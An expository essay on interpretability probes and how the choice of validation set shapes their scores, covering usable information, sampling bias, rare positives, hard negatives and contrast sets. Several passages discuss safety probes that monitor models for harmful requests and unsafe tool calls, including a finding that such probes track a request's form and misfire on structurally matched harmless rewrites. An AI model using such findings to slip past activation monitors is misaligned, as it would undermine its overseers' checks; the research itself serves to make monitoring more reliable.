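# How the choice of validation set changes what interpretability probes measure

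## Probes, validation sets and what "accessible" means

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to learn whether they reveal some property of the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the height of early probing work to 2016–2019, when researchers tried to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from the layers of language models. Researchers have since built probes for many other properties, including truthfulness and harmful requests. They score a probe on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that weren't used to train it. The score can change considerably with the choice of examples, even when the network and the probe stay the same.

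### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are mostly whole words and sometimes fragments of words. "Social security" is two tokens, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two words mean something very different together than apart. A model that predicts text well presumably has to represent the pair somewhere, and a probe is one way to look for that place.

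The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, the list has 3,584 numbers and there are 28 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a block called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there, so the vector after layer ℓ is

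h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its values are activations, and so are the intermediate values inside the attention and MLP blocks.

Suppose the input is "She applied for social security in May". When the token "security" enters the model, its vector is the same as it would be in "airport security" or "security guard". Attention can then carry information about "social" forward to "security", and after that the vector at "security" can differ between this phrase and other uses of the word. A probe for the phrase has to use the vector at "security", because models of this type process text from left to right and the vector at "social" cannot depend on the word after it.

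### Training a linear probe

To build the probe, a researcher collects passages of text, runs each through the model once, and saves the activation vector h at one chosen layer and one chosen token. Each saved vector gets a label: 1 if the token completes "social security", 0 if it does not. A linear probe has one weight for every number in the vector, plus a constant, and its output is the weighted sum

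s = w·h + b.

Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It then adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss on the training examples, where the loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. The language model stays fixed during training. To get a yes or no answer, the researcher sets a threshold, and the probe flags every token whose score exceeds it.

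A probe's success on its training examples is very weak evidence that it has found the property it is meant to detect. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of harmful requests in several languages, fits linear probes to 450 examples of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe with so many more weights than examples can fit almost any labels, even arbitrary ones. Only testing on fresh examples can show whether it has found the property or memorised its training data.

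### Scoring it

Imagine a validation set of 1,000 tokens, 100 of which complete the phrase. At some threshold the probe produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Phrase absent | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (90 + 855)/1,000 = 94.5%, but a probe that never flags anything would reach 90%. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positives that the probe flags, here 90/100 = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, here 45/900 = 5%. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that complete the phrase, here 90/135, or about 67%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), here about 0.77. Gurnee and colleagues made F1 their main measure because in their work the positive class mattered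 more than the negative one. Accuracy, precision and F1 change with the share of positives in the set, even when the probe's error rates stay the same.

Precision and recall can also help identify what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues took high recall and low precision for a property as a hint that a neuron responded to something broader than the property, or to several unrelated things. They took high precision and low recall as a hint that it responded to something narrower. A probe for "social security" that also fired on every mention of pensions would look too broad only if the validation set contained mentions of pensions.

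All of these figures are calculated at one threshold. AUROC, which some papers write as AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC cannot be calculated from the table, because it depends on the order of the raw scores and the table only records which side of the threshold they fell on. If flagged and unflagged were the only two scores, a positive would score above a negative with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and tie with probability 0.14, for an AUROC of 0.925. With the full range of scores, the AUROC for the same table could be anywhere from 0.855 to 0.995.

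### Training, choosing, reporting

A probing experiment needs separate labelled examples for training the probe's weights, for choosing settings such as the layer, penalty strength or threshold, and for producing the reported score. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models for word identity and grammatical form, split its data 70–10–20 for these purposes. Many machine-learning texts use "validation set" only for the second group. Probing researchers use the term more loosely. In its broad sense, it means any labelled examples outside the training data on which someone scores a probe, and this sense is more useful for asking what a score means.

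Researchers sometimes use the same data to choose a probe and to report its performance. The forum post *Try training token-level probes* selects its best probe by test score. Its author acknowledges that a third set would have been proper, but estimates that the effect was small because the scores varied little. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) pick the layer on one set and report AUROC on another for word pairs such as "social security". For 113 other tasks, they pick the penalty on a held-out slice of the training data, but choose each task's best layer by test score.

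Choosing the best layer on the same examples used to report its score inflates that score, because the top layer is partly the luckiest. If 30 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.90 and chance moved each measured value independently by about 0.01, the best of the 30 would score about 0.92 on average. In practice the layers share the same test examples, so their errors tend to move together and the inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid this modest inflation by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on another, but this split doesn't address where the examples came from.

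### Present, readable, used

If the probe scores well, one might conclude at least three things about "social security": that the information is present in the activations, that a simple probe can read it from them, or that the model uses it. Accessibility refers to the second conclusion. It is how well a probe of a stated kind can read a property from the activations, over a stated distribution of inputs.

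Saying that information is present in a representation is a weak claim. The standard measure of presence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they may be of no practical use to whoever holds them. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, adds that no deterministic processing can increase mutual information. By this measure, the layers of a language model could never improve on the raw text, so a probing study that estimated it would miss any useful work the layers do. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make a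 similar point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* by noting that we can train a network to classify a camera's photographs without concluding that the camera has learned to classify images.

Probe scores cannot establish that a model uses the information a probe reads from it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets. The models had to close each bracket with the right type, which requires tracking the most recently opened one. Probes could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between estimated and true depth on harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions those probes relied on did not lower the models' accuracy at all. Masking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy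 on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a link chosen at random. Further interventions suggested that the deleted directions contribute to the attention pattern, so it is safer to conclude that the models can do without them than that the models don't use them.

The bracket models are tiny, but similar gaps appear in larger ones. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B a linear method often recovers a concept's parent with reasonable accuracy, while edits along the same directions only weakly control the model's word predictions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features best aligned with a truth probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

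Hewitt is not much troubled by this, because other systems often build on a network and may use an intermediate layer that the original output hardly depended on. What can easily be extracted is therefore worth knowing for its own sake. That seems right for someone building a detector on the activations, but it doesn't help someone trying to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### Usable information

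Xu and colleagues gave readability a precise definition. Fix a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let R stand for the activations and Y for the label. The V-entropy of Y given R is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of E[ −log f(R)(Y) ],

where f(R)(Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true label after receiving R. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictor receives nothing and has to give one fixed probability for every example. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

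I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Suppose half the examples contain the phrase. Without the activations, the best a predictor can do is assign a probability of 50% every time, for a loss of 1 bit per example. If the best linear probe reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, the activations hold 0.8 bits of linearly usable information about the phrase. The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so the difference is never negative. When V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. When V is restricted, computation can create usable information, as decryption does, so a later layer can make information accessible that was not accessible in an earlier layer. As Hewitt notes, a probing experiment scored by its logarithmic loss estimates usable information, usually relative to a baseline such as a probe on the input vectors.

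What counts as accessible depends heavily on the family of probes. In the 25 models of Li and Subramani, linear classifiers identified a word's dictionary form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers and did steadily worse towards the last. In one model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Small non-linear networks lost less, so some of the information was evidently still present in the later layers in a form that linear classifiers could not extract. But more powerful probes can also memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label that no language model could have learned. Non-linear probes did far better than linear ones on these labels but only slightly better on real parts of speech. We may therefore get a higher score from a more powerful family without learning more about the activations.

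*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, two properties that researchers often treat as one and call linearity. A model represents its features linearly if its activation vector is a sum of fixed directions, one for each feature, scaled by how strongly the feature is active. Features are linearly accessible if, for each one, a weighted sum of the activations recovers its value to within a small error. Let m be the number of features and k the most that are active at once. If the features are represented linearly but can be read by any method, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons suffice. If they must also be read linearly, on the order of k² log m suffice, and the paper proves that this is close to the minimum. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed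 in the first case and quadruples them in the second.

The reason is interference between features. A linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, so when k features are active, each overlap must stay below about 1/k of the permitted error. Keeping directions that close to perpendicular takes more dimensions. The lower limit on dimensions also applies to yes-or-no features read with a threshold, such as "social security". A model with too few neurons could therefore store the phrase as a direction even though no linear probe could recover it on every input.

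### Which inputs?

Garg and colleagues define recovery over a set of inputs and require success on every input in it. V-information is less strict because it takes an expectation over pairs of activations and labels, but those pairs must come from some distribution. The accessibility of "social security" at a given layer is undefined until someone specifies that distribution.

Changing the population can change the usable information from nearly one bit to zero. Suppose a probe reads the vectors that enter the first layer, before any attention, and the phrase makes up half the examples. If the other half are tokens drawn at random from ordinary text, and "security" outside the phrase accounts for one in 10,000 of those tokens, a linear probe that singles out the vector for "security" reduces the loss from 1 bit to about 0.001, so nearly the whole bit is usable. If the other half is instead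 "security" in other phrases, such as "airport security" and "national security", every vector is identical, so the best predictor gives 50% for every example and the usable information is zero. Both figures are correct, and the model, layer, probe family and property are the same in both cases.

More data will not remove V-information's dependence on the data distribution. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples approaches the true V-information at a rate that depends on the number of samples and the complexity of the model family, but the proof assumes that the samples come from the distribution being measured. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) use this dependence to compare datasets, or slices of one dataset, by holding the model family fixed and measuring how much usable information each contains.

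According to Hewitt and Liang, a probing experiment can test whether a representation has features that predict a property on held-out examples better than a baseline, and that a specific family of functions can access after training in a specific manner on a specific dataset. Their description is precise about nearly every condition, but it does not specify which held-out examples to use.

One view is that a validation set should mirror the distribution of interest, meaning the inputs the researcher's claim covers, at their natural frequencies. For a claim about web text, this means a random sample of web text. If the probe is supposed to detect a two-word phrase containing "security", most of the negatives in that sample will have nothing to do with either word. The opposing view is that someone should build the set by hand around negatives that resemble the positives, because a probe that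 merely detects "security" will score very well until it is tested on examples like "airport security".

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them refer to other people, so the probe may detect people in general. If the dataset contains only the names of politicians and other people, the probe may detect political content in general, and the dataset has no examples like "The Democratic Party" that would reveal this. The choice of negatives also affects where in a network a property seems to be represented. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* found that harmful requests were easiest to distinguish from easy negatives in the early to middle layers, and from hard negatives in substantially later layers. Researchers who want to say where, or how well, a model represents harmfulness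 therefore first need to decide whether their validation set should resemble the inputs they care about or test for the confusions they are worried about.

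## The case for validating on an unbiased sample

A probe's score on the thousand tokens in its validation set matters only as an estimate of how the probe would do on every input the claim covers, most of which no one will ever label. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in a language-model test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the mean score over that population as the real target. As the number of draws grows, their average score approaches this mean.

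An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repeated samples would equal the true value. A probe's average error on a validation set is an unbiased estimate of its error on the distribution of interest when the examples are a random sample from that distribution. Estimates of usable information have the same requirement.

### Where the bias comes from

Divide the inputs into subgroups, such as ordinary tokens and uses of "security" outside the phrase "social security". Let p_s be the share of subgroup s in the distribution of interest and e_s the probe's error rate on it. The true error is

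R = Σ p_s e_s.

Now suppose the validation set contains the same subgroups in different shares, q_s, with a fair draw of examples inside each one. Its expected error is

T = Σ q_s e_s,

and the bias is the difference:

T − R = Σ (q_s − p_s) e_s.

The differences q_s − p_s add up to zero, so the bias disappears if the probe has the same error rate everywhere. The bias grows as the shares get further from their natural values and as the error rates differ more from each other. It does not depend on the number of examples, so adding more in the same wrong shares makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias unchanged.

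The same formula applies to recall, with shares taken among the positives, and to the false-positive rate, with shares taken among the negatives. It also applies to AUROC when only the mix of negatives changes, because AUROC is an average over the kinds of negative. Precision and F1 are ratios, so the formula does not apply to them exactly.

A random sample gives every subgroup of inputs its natural share in expectation, even if nobody has thought of that subgroup or measured its frequency. To set the shares correctly by hand, a researcher would need to list all the subgroups on which the probe's error rate differs and know the natural frequency of each. A hand-built set might include "airport security", which I consider an obvious confusion, but the probe might instead fail on price lists, misspelled names or text in Portuguese.

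### When the better probe looks worse

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and the rest are easy, and we want to choose between two probes.

| | Error on hard inputs | Error on easy inputs | True error (1% hard) | Error on a test that is half hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 20% | 0.1% | 0.30% | 10.05% |
| Probe B | 5% | 1% | 1.04% | 3.0% |

Probe A's true error is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or 0.30%, and the same calculation gives 1.04% for probe B. Over a million inputs, A makes about 3,000 mistakes and B makes 10,400. But on a test where half the examples are hard, A's error is over three times B's, because the test's bias adds 0.49 × 19.9 = 9.75 percentage points to A's error and 0.49 × 4 = 1.96 points to B's. B looks better when more than about 5.7% of the examples are hard.

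One sensible objection is that a mistake on a hard input may be worse than a mistake on an easy one. If it is more than about six times as bad, B really is the better probe. But a test that is half hard gives each hard-input mistake 99 times its natural weight relative to an easy one, and it is unlikely that anyone chose that weight deliberately. If some mistakes are worse than others, it is better to write down how much worse and apply those weights to error rates measured on an unbiased sample. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used explicit weights of this kind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for benign prompts.

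### Layers, thresholds and penalties

Probes A and B could also be the same kind of probe trained at two different layers, or with two different penalties on large weights. To choose between such candidates, a researcher calculates the validation error of each and keeps the probe with the lowest. The bias can affect this choice because each candidate has its own error rates on the subgroups, and therefore its own bias. If the bias were the same for every candidate, the choice would still be right.

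A biased validation set can also lead researchers to choose the wrong threshold. Suppose that at some threshold a probe flags 0.5% of ordinary negatives and 20% of hard ones, and that hard negatives are 1% of all negatives in natural data. The probe's false-positive rate on natural data is about 0.7%, but on a validation set where half the negatives are hard, it is 10.25%. A researcher who can tolerate 1% false alarms would reject this threshold and raise it, and the probe would then miss positives it could have caught. If the validation set had too few hard negatives, the researcher would underestimate the false-positive rate and could set the threshold too low.

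Cross-validation doesn't correct for a biased training sample, because its test examples come from that same sample. In K-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the training data into K parts and, for each part, trains a probe on the others and tests it on that part. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that choosing a model this way is biased when the training inputs have a different distribution from the target population. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) adds that settings tuned on the source data can turn out overfitted or overconfident on the target. Both papers describe a correction that reweights the validation examples, which requires estimating how much more common each input is in one distribution than in the other.

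Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how the validation set affects the choice of layer. They took 500 medical exam questions and had a language model rewrite each one, with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and casual internet English. They trained probes on the textbook versions to detect whether the answer was correct. When they chose each model's layer by its score on textbook text alone, AUROC was 0.160 lower on the other three styles than on textbook text, averaged over four models. When they chose the layer with the best mean score over all four styles, the gap was 0.080.

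Part of that difference comes from how the layers were selected. The layer chosen for textbook text is the one with the highest textbook score, which widens the gap. Mishra and colleagues also chose the layers and measured the gaps on the same held-out questions. Weighting the four styles equally is no more natural than weighting only one. A hospital's system might receive mostly shorthand, and the best layer for it would depend on that.

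In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied probe thresholds for software agents, which are language models that act by calling tools. Gao set the thresholds on calibration data so that the probes would raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases. On the test data, the false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%, which Gao attributes to a mismatch between the calibration and test data.

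Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose thresholds on short prompts and included random traffic with very long prompts only in the test set. They reasoned that nobody should tune a threshold on the distribution used for the final test. This prevents one kind of inflated result, but the thresholds are then the best ones for short prompts, even if the product's users send something different.

### How samples become biased

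Few researchers set out to build a biased sample. More often they use the data that is available, or they clean it.

Public datasets are the most convenient source of validation data. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) pooled 29 of them, with 168,440 examples in all, to train probes that separate malicious prompts from benign ones. In cross-validation on the pool, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. When they held out one whole dataset at a time, AUROC for five kinds of probe fell to between 0.81 and 0.92. The 0.998 figure is accurate for prompts drawn from those 29 datasets in those proportions, a mixture no product receives. The lower figures don't estimate performance on live traffic either, but they show how much measured performance depends on the source of the prompts.

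Curated text also tends to be tidier than what people type. David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. When they added about three ordinary errors to each prompt, the linear probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate dropped from 97.4% to 85.4%. They designed these errors as a stress test and did not match them to errors measured in real users, so the loss might be smaller on a random sample of real prompts.

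Validation sets are also often written from templates. A researcher fills a few sentence frames with different words, which gives thousands of examples but only a few contexts. The examples within each subgroup are then unrepresentative too. If the error rate on the templated version of subgroup s is e′_s, the bias has a second term, Σ q_s (e′_s − e_s), which correcting the subgroup shares does not remove. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends measuring how much a probe gains from familiar frames by comparing random cross-validation with cross-validation that keeps each context on one side of the split.

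Text written by a language model can also make a probe look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on medical exam questions that a language model had rewritten, then tested it on 500 items from a different medical exam. It did barely better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.561. When the same model rewrote the questions and answers of 100 of those items, AUROC rose to 0.727. Rewriting only the questions gave 0.559. They can't say which property of the fully rewritten text raised the score, but a validation set made entirely of such text would have hidden the probe's failure on the original items.

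Some researchers drop examples on which labellers disagree. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) measured how much easier the remaining examples are. Five people labelled each of 1,173 tweets from OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive language. The competing systems' average F1 was 0.915 on tweets where all five labellers agreed, 0.817 where four agreed and 0.656 where the split was three to two. Anyone who kept only the unanimous tweets would therefore report a score that is too high for Twitter as a whole. The systems were text classifiers, not probes, but the sampling problem is the same.

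Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that test sets should contain more of the ambiguous cases. An advocate of random sampling would not go that far. By their own estimate, all five labellers would agree on about 69% of a general pool of 400,000 tweets and split three to two on 12%. The corresponding shares in the OffensEval sample were 76% and 10%, so the competition already had roughly the natural mixture. In this respect its high scores were about right, and a test with extra ambiguous tweets would have made the systems look worse than they are in ordinary use. (The competition did have more than twice the natural share of offensive tweets, which is a separate distortion.)

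Keeping only clear cases has much the same effect, even when there is only one labeller. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and discarded those rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. The probes' mean AUROC on the remaining examples was above 0.91. A yes-or-no label for a conversation rated 5 would be close to arbitrary, which is a reason to filter such cases out. But a deployed probe also has to score conversations like the discarded ones, and the AUROC doesn't cover them.

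Filtering the validation set is harmless if you narrow the claim to match. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) kept only the emails that the language model correctly classified as spam or not spam. They wanted to know whether a probe could find information the model had, and misclassified emails are of no use for that, so their distribution of interest was the emails the model gets right. Someone who wants to filter an inbox would need a sample that also includes the emails the model gets wrong.

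### Too few positives

The main difficulty with random sampling is that many properties are rare. If one token in 10,000 completes the phrase "social security", a random sample of 10,000 tokens contains one positive on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. With k independent positives and a true recall of r, the standard error of the measured recall is √(r(1 − r)/k). For a recall of 90%, this is 9.5 percentage points with 10 positives and 3 points with 100. A random sample would need about a million tokens to contain 100 positives.

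A random sample contains few positive examples of a rare property, so it can give almost no information about how often a probe misses that property. This is a minor problem for a fixed phrase, since a short script can label a million tokens, but a much more serious one for properties that need a person's judgement, such as deception. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because nearly every random example is a negative. With 10,000 negatives and a true false-positive rate of 1%, the standard error is only 0.1 percentage points.

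Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists a large enough sample and a match to deployment as separate requirements for a safety evaluation. Random sampling from the right population satisfies only the second. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, and we can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence once this chance falls below 5%. Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 trials without an error; for a 5% rate, it takes 59. So even if a probe catches every positive in the validation set, the set must contain at least 59 independent positives to show with 95% confidence that the probe's recall is above 95%.

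Gao arrives at the same number for thresholds, finding that at least 59 independent negatives are needed to set one that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. On one benchmark of web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 negatives, too few even for a 10% limit, and so left the threshold unset rather than report a false-alarm rate of zero.

All of these calculations assume independent examples. Rare positives often come in clusters, such as several paragraphs from one document or repeated answers to one prompt. If n examples fall into clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between two examples in the same cluster, they are worth about

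n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 100 positives in clusters of 10 are worth about 18. With ρ = 1 they are worth 10, one for each cluster. Miller gives a real case from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. After allowing for the clusters, the standard error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

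In *PRISM* (October 2026), Bonás, Almeida and colleagues gave language models harmful requests together with tools that could carry them out, and recorded whether the models proposed an unsafe tool call. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict this from the activation at the last token of the prompt, and chose the layer that scored best on a validation set of 16 scenarios in 11 families of related requests. With five languages and 32 sampled responses to each prompt, the set came to 2,560 responses per model.

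For Qwen3.5-9B, two of those 2,560 responses were unsafe, both from the same family. The probe at the chosen layer had an accuracy of 93.83%, while a rule that always predicts "safe" would have scored 99.92%. Bonás and colleagues sensibly used balanced accuracy instead, which averages the recall on unsafe and safe responses, and the probe scored 96.91%. Together, the accuracy and balanced accuracy imply that the probe caught both unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 158 safe ones. If it had missed one of the two unsafe responses, its balanced accuracy would have been about 72%.

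The number of responses also makes the set look bigger than it was. The probe reads the activation before the model generates a response, so all 32 responses to a prompt share one activation and one prediction. The set therefore had only 80 distinct inputs, and the 160 flagged responses correspond to five of them.

The usual error bars also could not reveal how little evidence there was. Bonás and colleagues resampled the families 10,000 times to get a confidence interval, but 3,491 of the resamples contained no unsafe responses, which leaves balanced accuracy undefined. This is expected when all the unsafe responses come from one family, since a random draw of 11 families with replacement misses any given one about 35% of the time. The remaining resamples all included that family, so a narrow interval would have meant very little. They acknowledge this, and describe Qwen's chosen layer as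 less reliable than those of the models with more positives. The requests were also all harmful, and unsafe calls would presumably be rarer still in ordinary traffic.

With so few positives, there may be none to spare for validation. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positives. For their main results, they fixed the settings in advance because they assumed that anyone with that few positives would need them all for training. They could test the probes on a balanced set only because they had simulated the scarcity.

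Advocates of random sampling reply that noise is easier to deal with than bias. More labels reduce noise, provided they come from new documents or new families of prompts. Researchers can usually estimate noise from the sample itself, although the Qwen case shows that even this requires more than one cluster of positives. They can't estimate the size of a set's bias from the biased set alone. Researchers can also plan for noise. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* advises them to decide beforehand on the smallest effect they care about, work out how many examples would detect it, and report a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered. If positives are too rare for this, researchers can sample the rare groups more heavily and weight them back to their natural shares.

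For some questions, such as which probe makes fewer mistakes overall, the noise is not a problem. On a random sample of 1,000 inputs, probe A would make about three mistakes and probe B about ten, a difference of about twice its standard error. With 10,000 inputs, the difference would be over six times its standard error. Miller recommends scoring both probes on the same examples and analysing the differences, which reduces the noise further when the probes tend to fail on the same inputs. But a sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 hard inputs, so it would be nearly useless for comparing the probes on hard inputs.

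I don't think the reply succeeds in every case, because an unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. If the true recall is 90%, an estimate from four random positives is typically off by 15 points. An estimate from 400 independent, hand-picked positives with a bias of 5 points is typically off by only about 5.2, so the biased set gives a much better estimate. But a researcher with only the hand-picked positives cannot tell whether the bias is 5 points or 30.

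## The case for a validation set built around similar negatives

A random sample gives a fair estimate of how often a probe is wrong. But many researchers want to know which property the probe detects, and a low error rate on natural data can fail to show this, because such data seldom contains inputs that have one of two correlated properties without the other.

Suppose properties A and B have different labels on a share d of inputs. A probe's error rates for detecting A and B can differ by at most d, because the labels agree on all other inputs. If d is one in 10,000, a perfect detector of B is 99.99% accurate as a detector of A, and a random sample of 10,000 inputs contains about one example that could expose the difference. Such a small gap can be ignored when the goal is only to flag A in natural data, but not when claiming that the network represents A.

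Closely correlated properties are common in language. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that labels each word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may be recognizing the words themselves. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar correlation, between whether a sentence is grammatical and how likely it is to occur.

### Politicians, people and politics

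The probe for politicians that Gurnee and colleagues use as an example has at least two rivals, and each fails on a different kind of input:

| Input | Politician? | Person? | Political? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's name | yes | yes | yes |
| Another person's name | no | yes | no |
| "The Democratic Party" | no | no | yes |
| Most random tokens | no | no | no |

Suppose a validation set contains 500 politicians' names and 500 random tokens, 10 of which belong to other people's names. A probe that detects people flags all the politicians and only those 10 negatives, so it appears to detect politicians with 99% accuracy. If we replace the random tokens with the names of athletes and actors, its accuracy falls to 50%. But a probe for political content now gets every example right, because politicians are the only political inputs left in the set.

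Gurnee and colleagues want negatives that create the most "conceptual separation" between the property of interest and everything that correlates with it. Their experiments show how easily negatives can fail to do this. They found neurons that responded to the names of athletes in particular sports. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of the inputs that activated it. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

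A validation set whose negatives include both other people's names and political phrases would rule out both rival properties in the table. A probe for people involved in politics would still pass unless the negatives also included lobbyists and political journalists. For any finite set of examples, other properties match every label in the set but differ elsewhere, so no choice of negatives can separate "politician" from all of its rivals. Gurnee and colleagues therefore say the remedy depends on the researcher's intent and the nature of the property.

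Putting many kinds of negative into one set also makes each failure harder to see. If there are ten kinds in equal numbers and the probe wrongly flags every example of one kind and nothing else, its overall false-positive rate is only 10%. It is better to report a separate rate for each kind.

### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Changing just enough of an input to flip its label can rule out many rival explanations for a probe's accuracy at once. The topic, the length and most of the wording stay the same, so a probe can't use them to tell the two versions apart. Linguists have long used this method to study sounds. "Bat" and "pat" are a minimal pair, two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, which shows that English treats the two sounds as distinct.

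In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) trace the term "minimal pair" to Pike (1946) and extend the pair to a larger set. They start from an ordinary test example x, which they call the pivot. A contrast set is a sample of inputs x′ within a small distance of the pivot, d(x, x′) < ε, each with its correct label. In practice, they relied on experts to judge what counts as close, and the experts usually made changes that flipped the label. For example, they changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the "with" phrase describes the demanding instead of the talks.

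They also introduced a stricter score, contrast consistency, which is the share of sets in which a model labels every member correctly, including the pivot. A model that ignores the change can get one label right in every pair, which gives it 50% accuracy but zero consistency.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model on each that was at or near the best of its time. All ten models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and F1 on a reading test fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. On sentences like the one about the talks, a parser that scored 95.7% on a standard collection had a consistency of only 17.3%. People did about as well on the edited film reviews as on the originals (93.9% and 94.3%), so the edits don't seem to have made the reviews harder for them. But people's score fell by 6.8 points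 on one of the reading tests, so extra difficulty may explain part of the drop there.

Some researchers score a probe by whether it ranks the two members of each pair correctly. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports the share of pairs in which the probe gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This is an easier test than classifying each sentence alone. Suppose the positive and negative score 3 and 2 in one pair, and 1 and 0 in another. The probe ranks both pairs correctly. But the second positive scores below the first negative, so the AUROC is only 0.75 and no threshold classifies all four sentences correctly.

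### Recent tests of probes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones and found accuracies above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these correctly. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless content to break up the structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

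This is strong evidence that the probes detected the form of the request, but weaker evidence that the activations contain no information about harmfulness. The training negatives were ordinary instructions and questions, so training didn't require the probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the same form. A probe trained on better data might have distinguished them.

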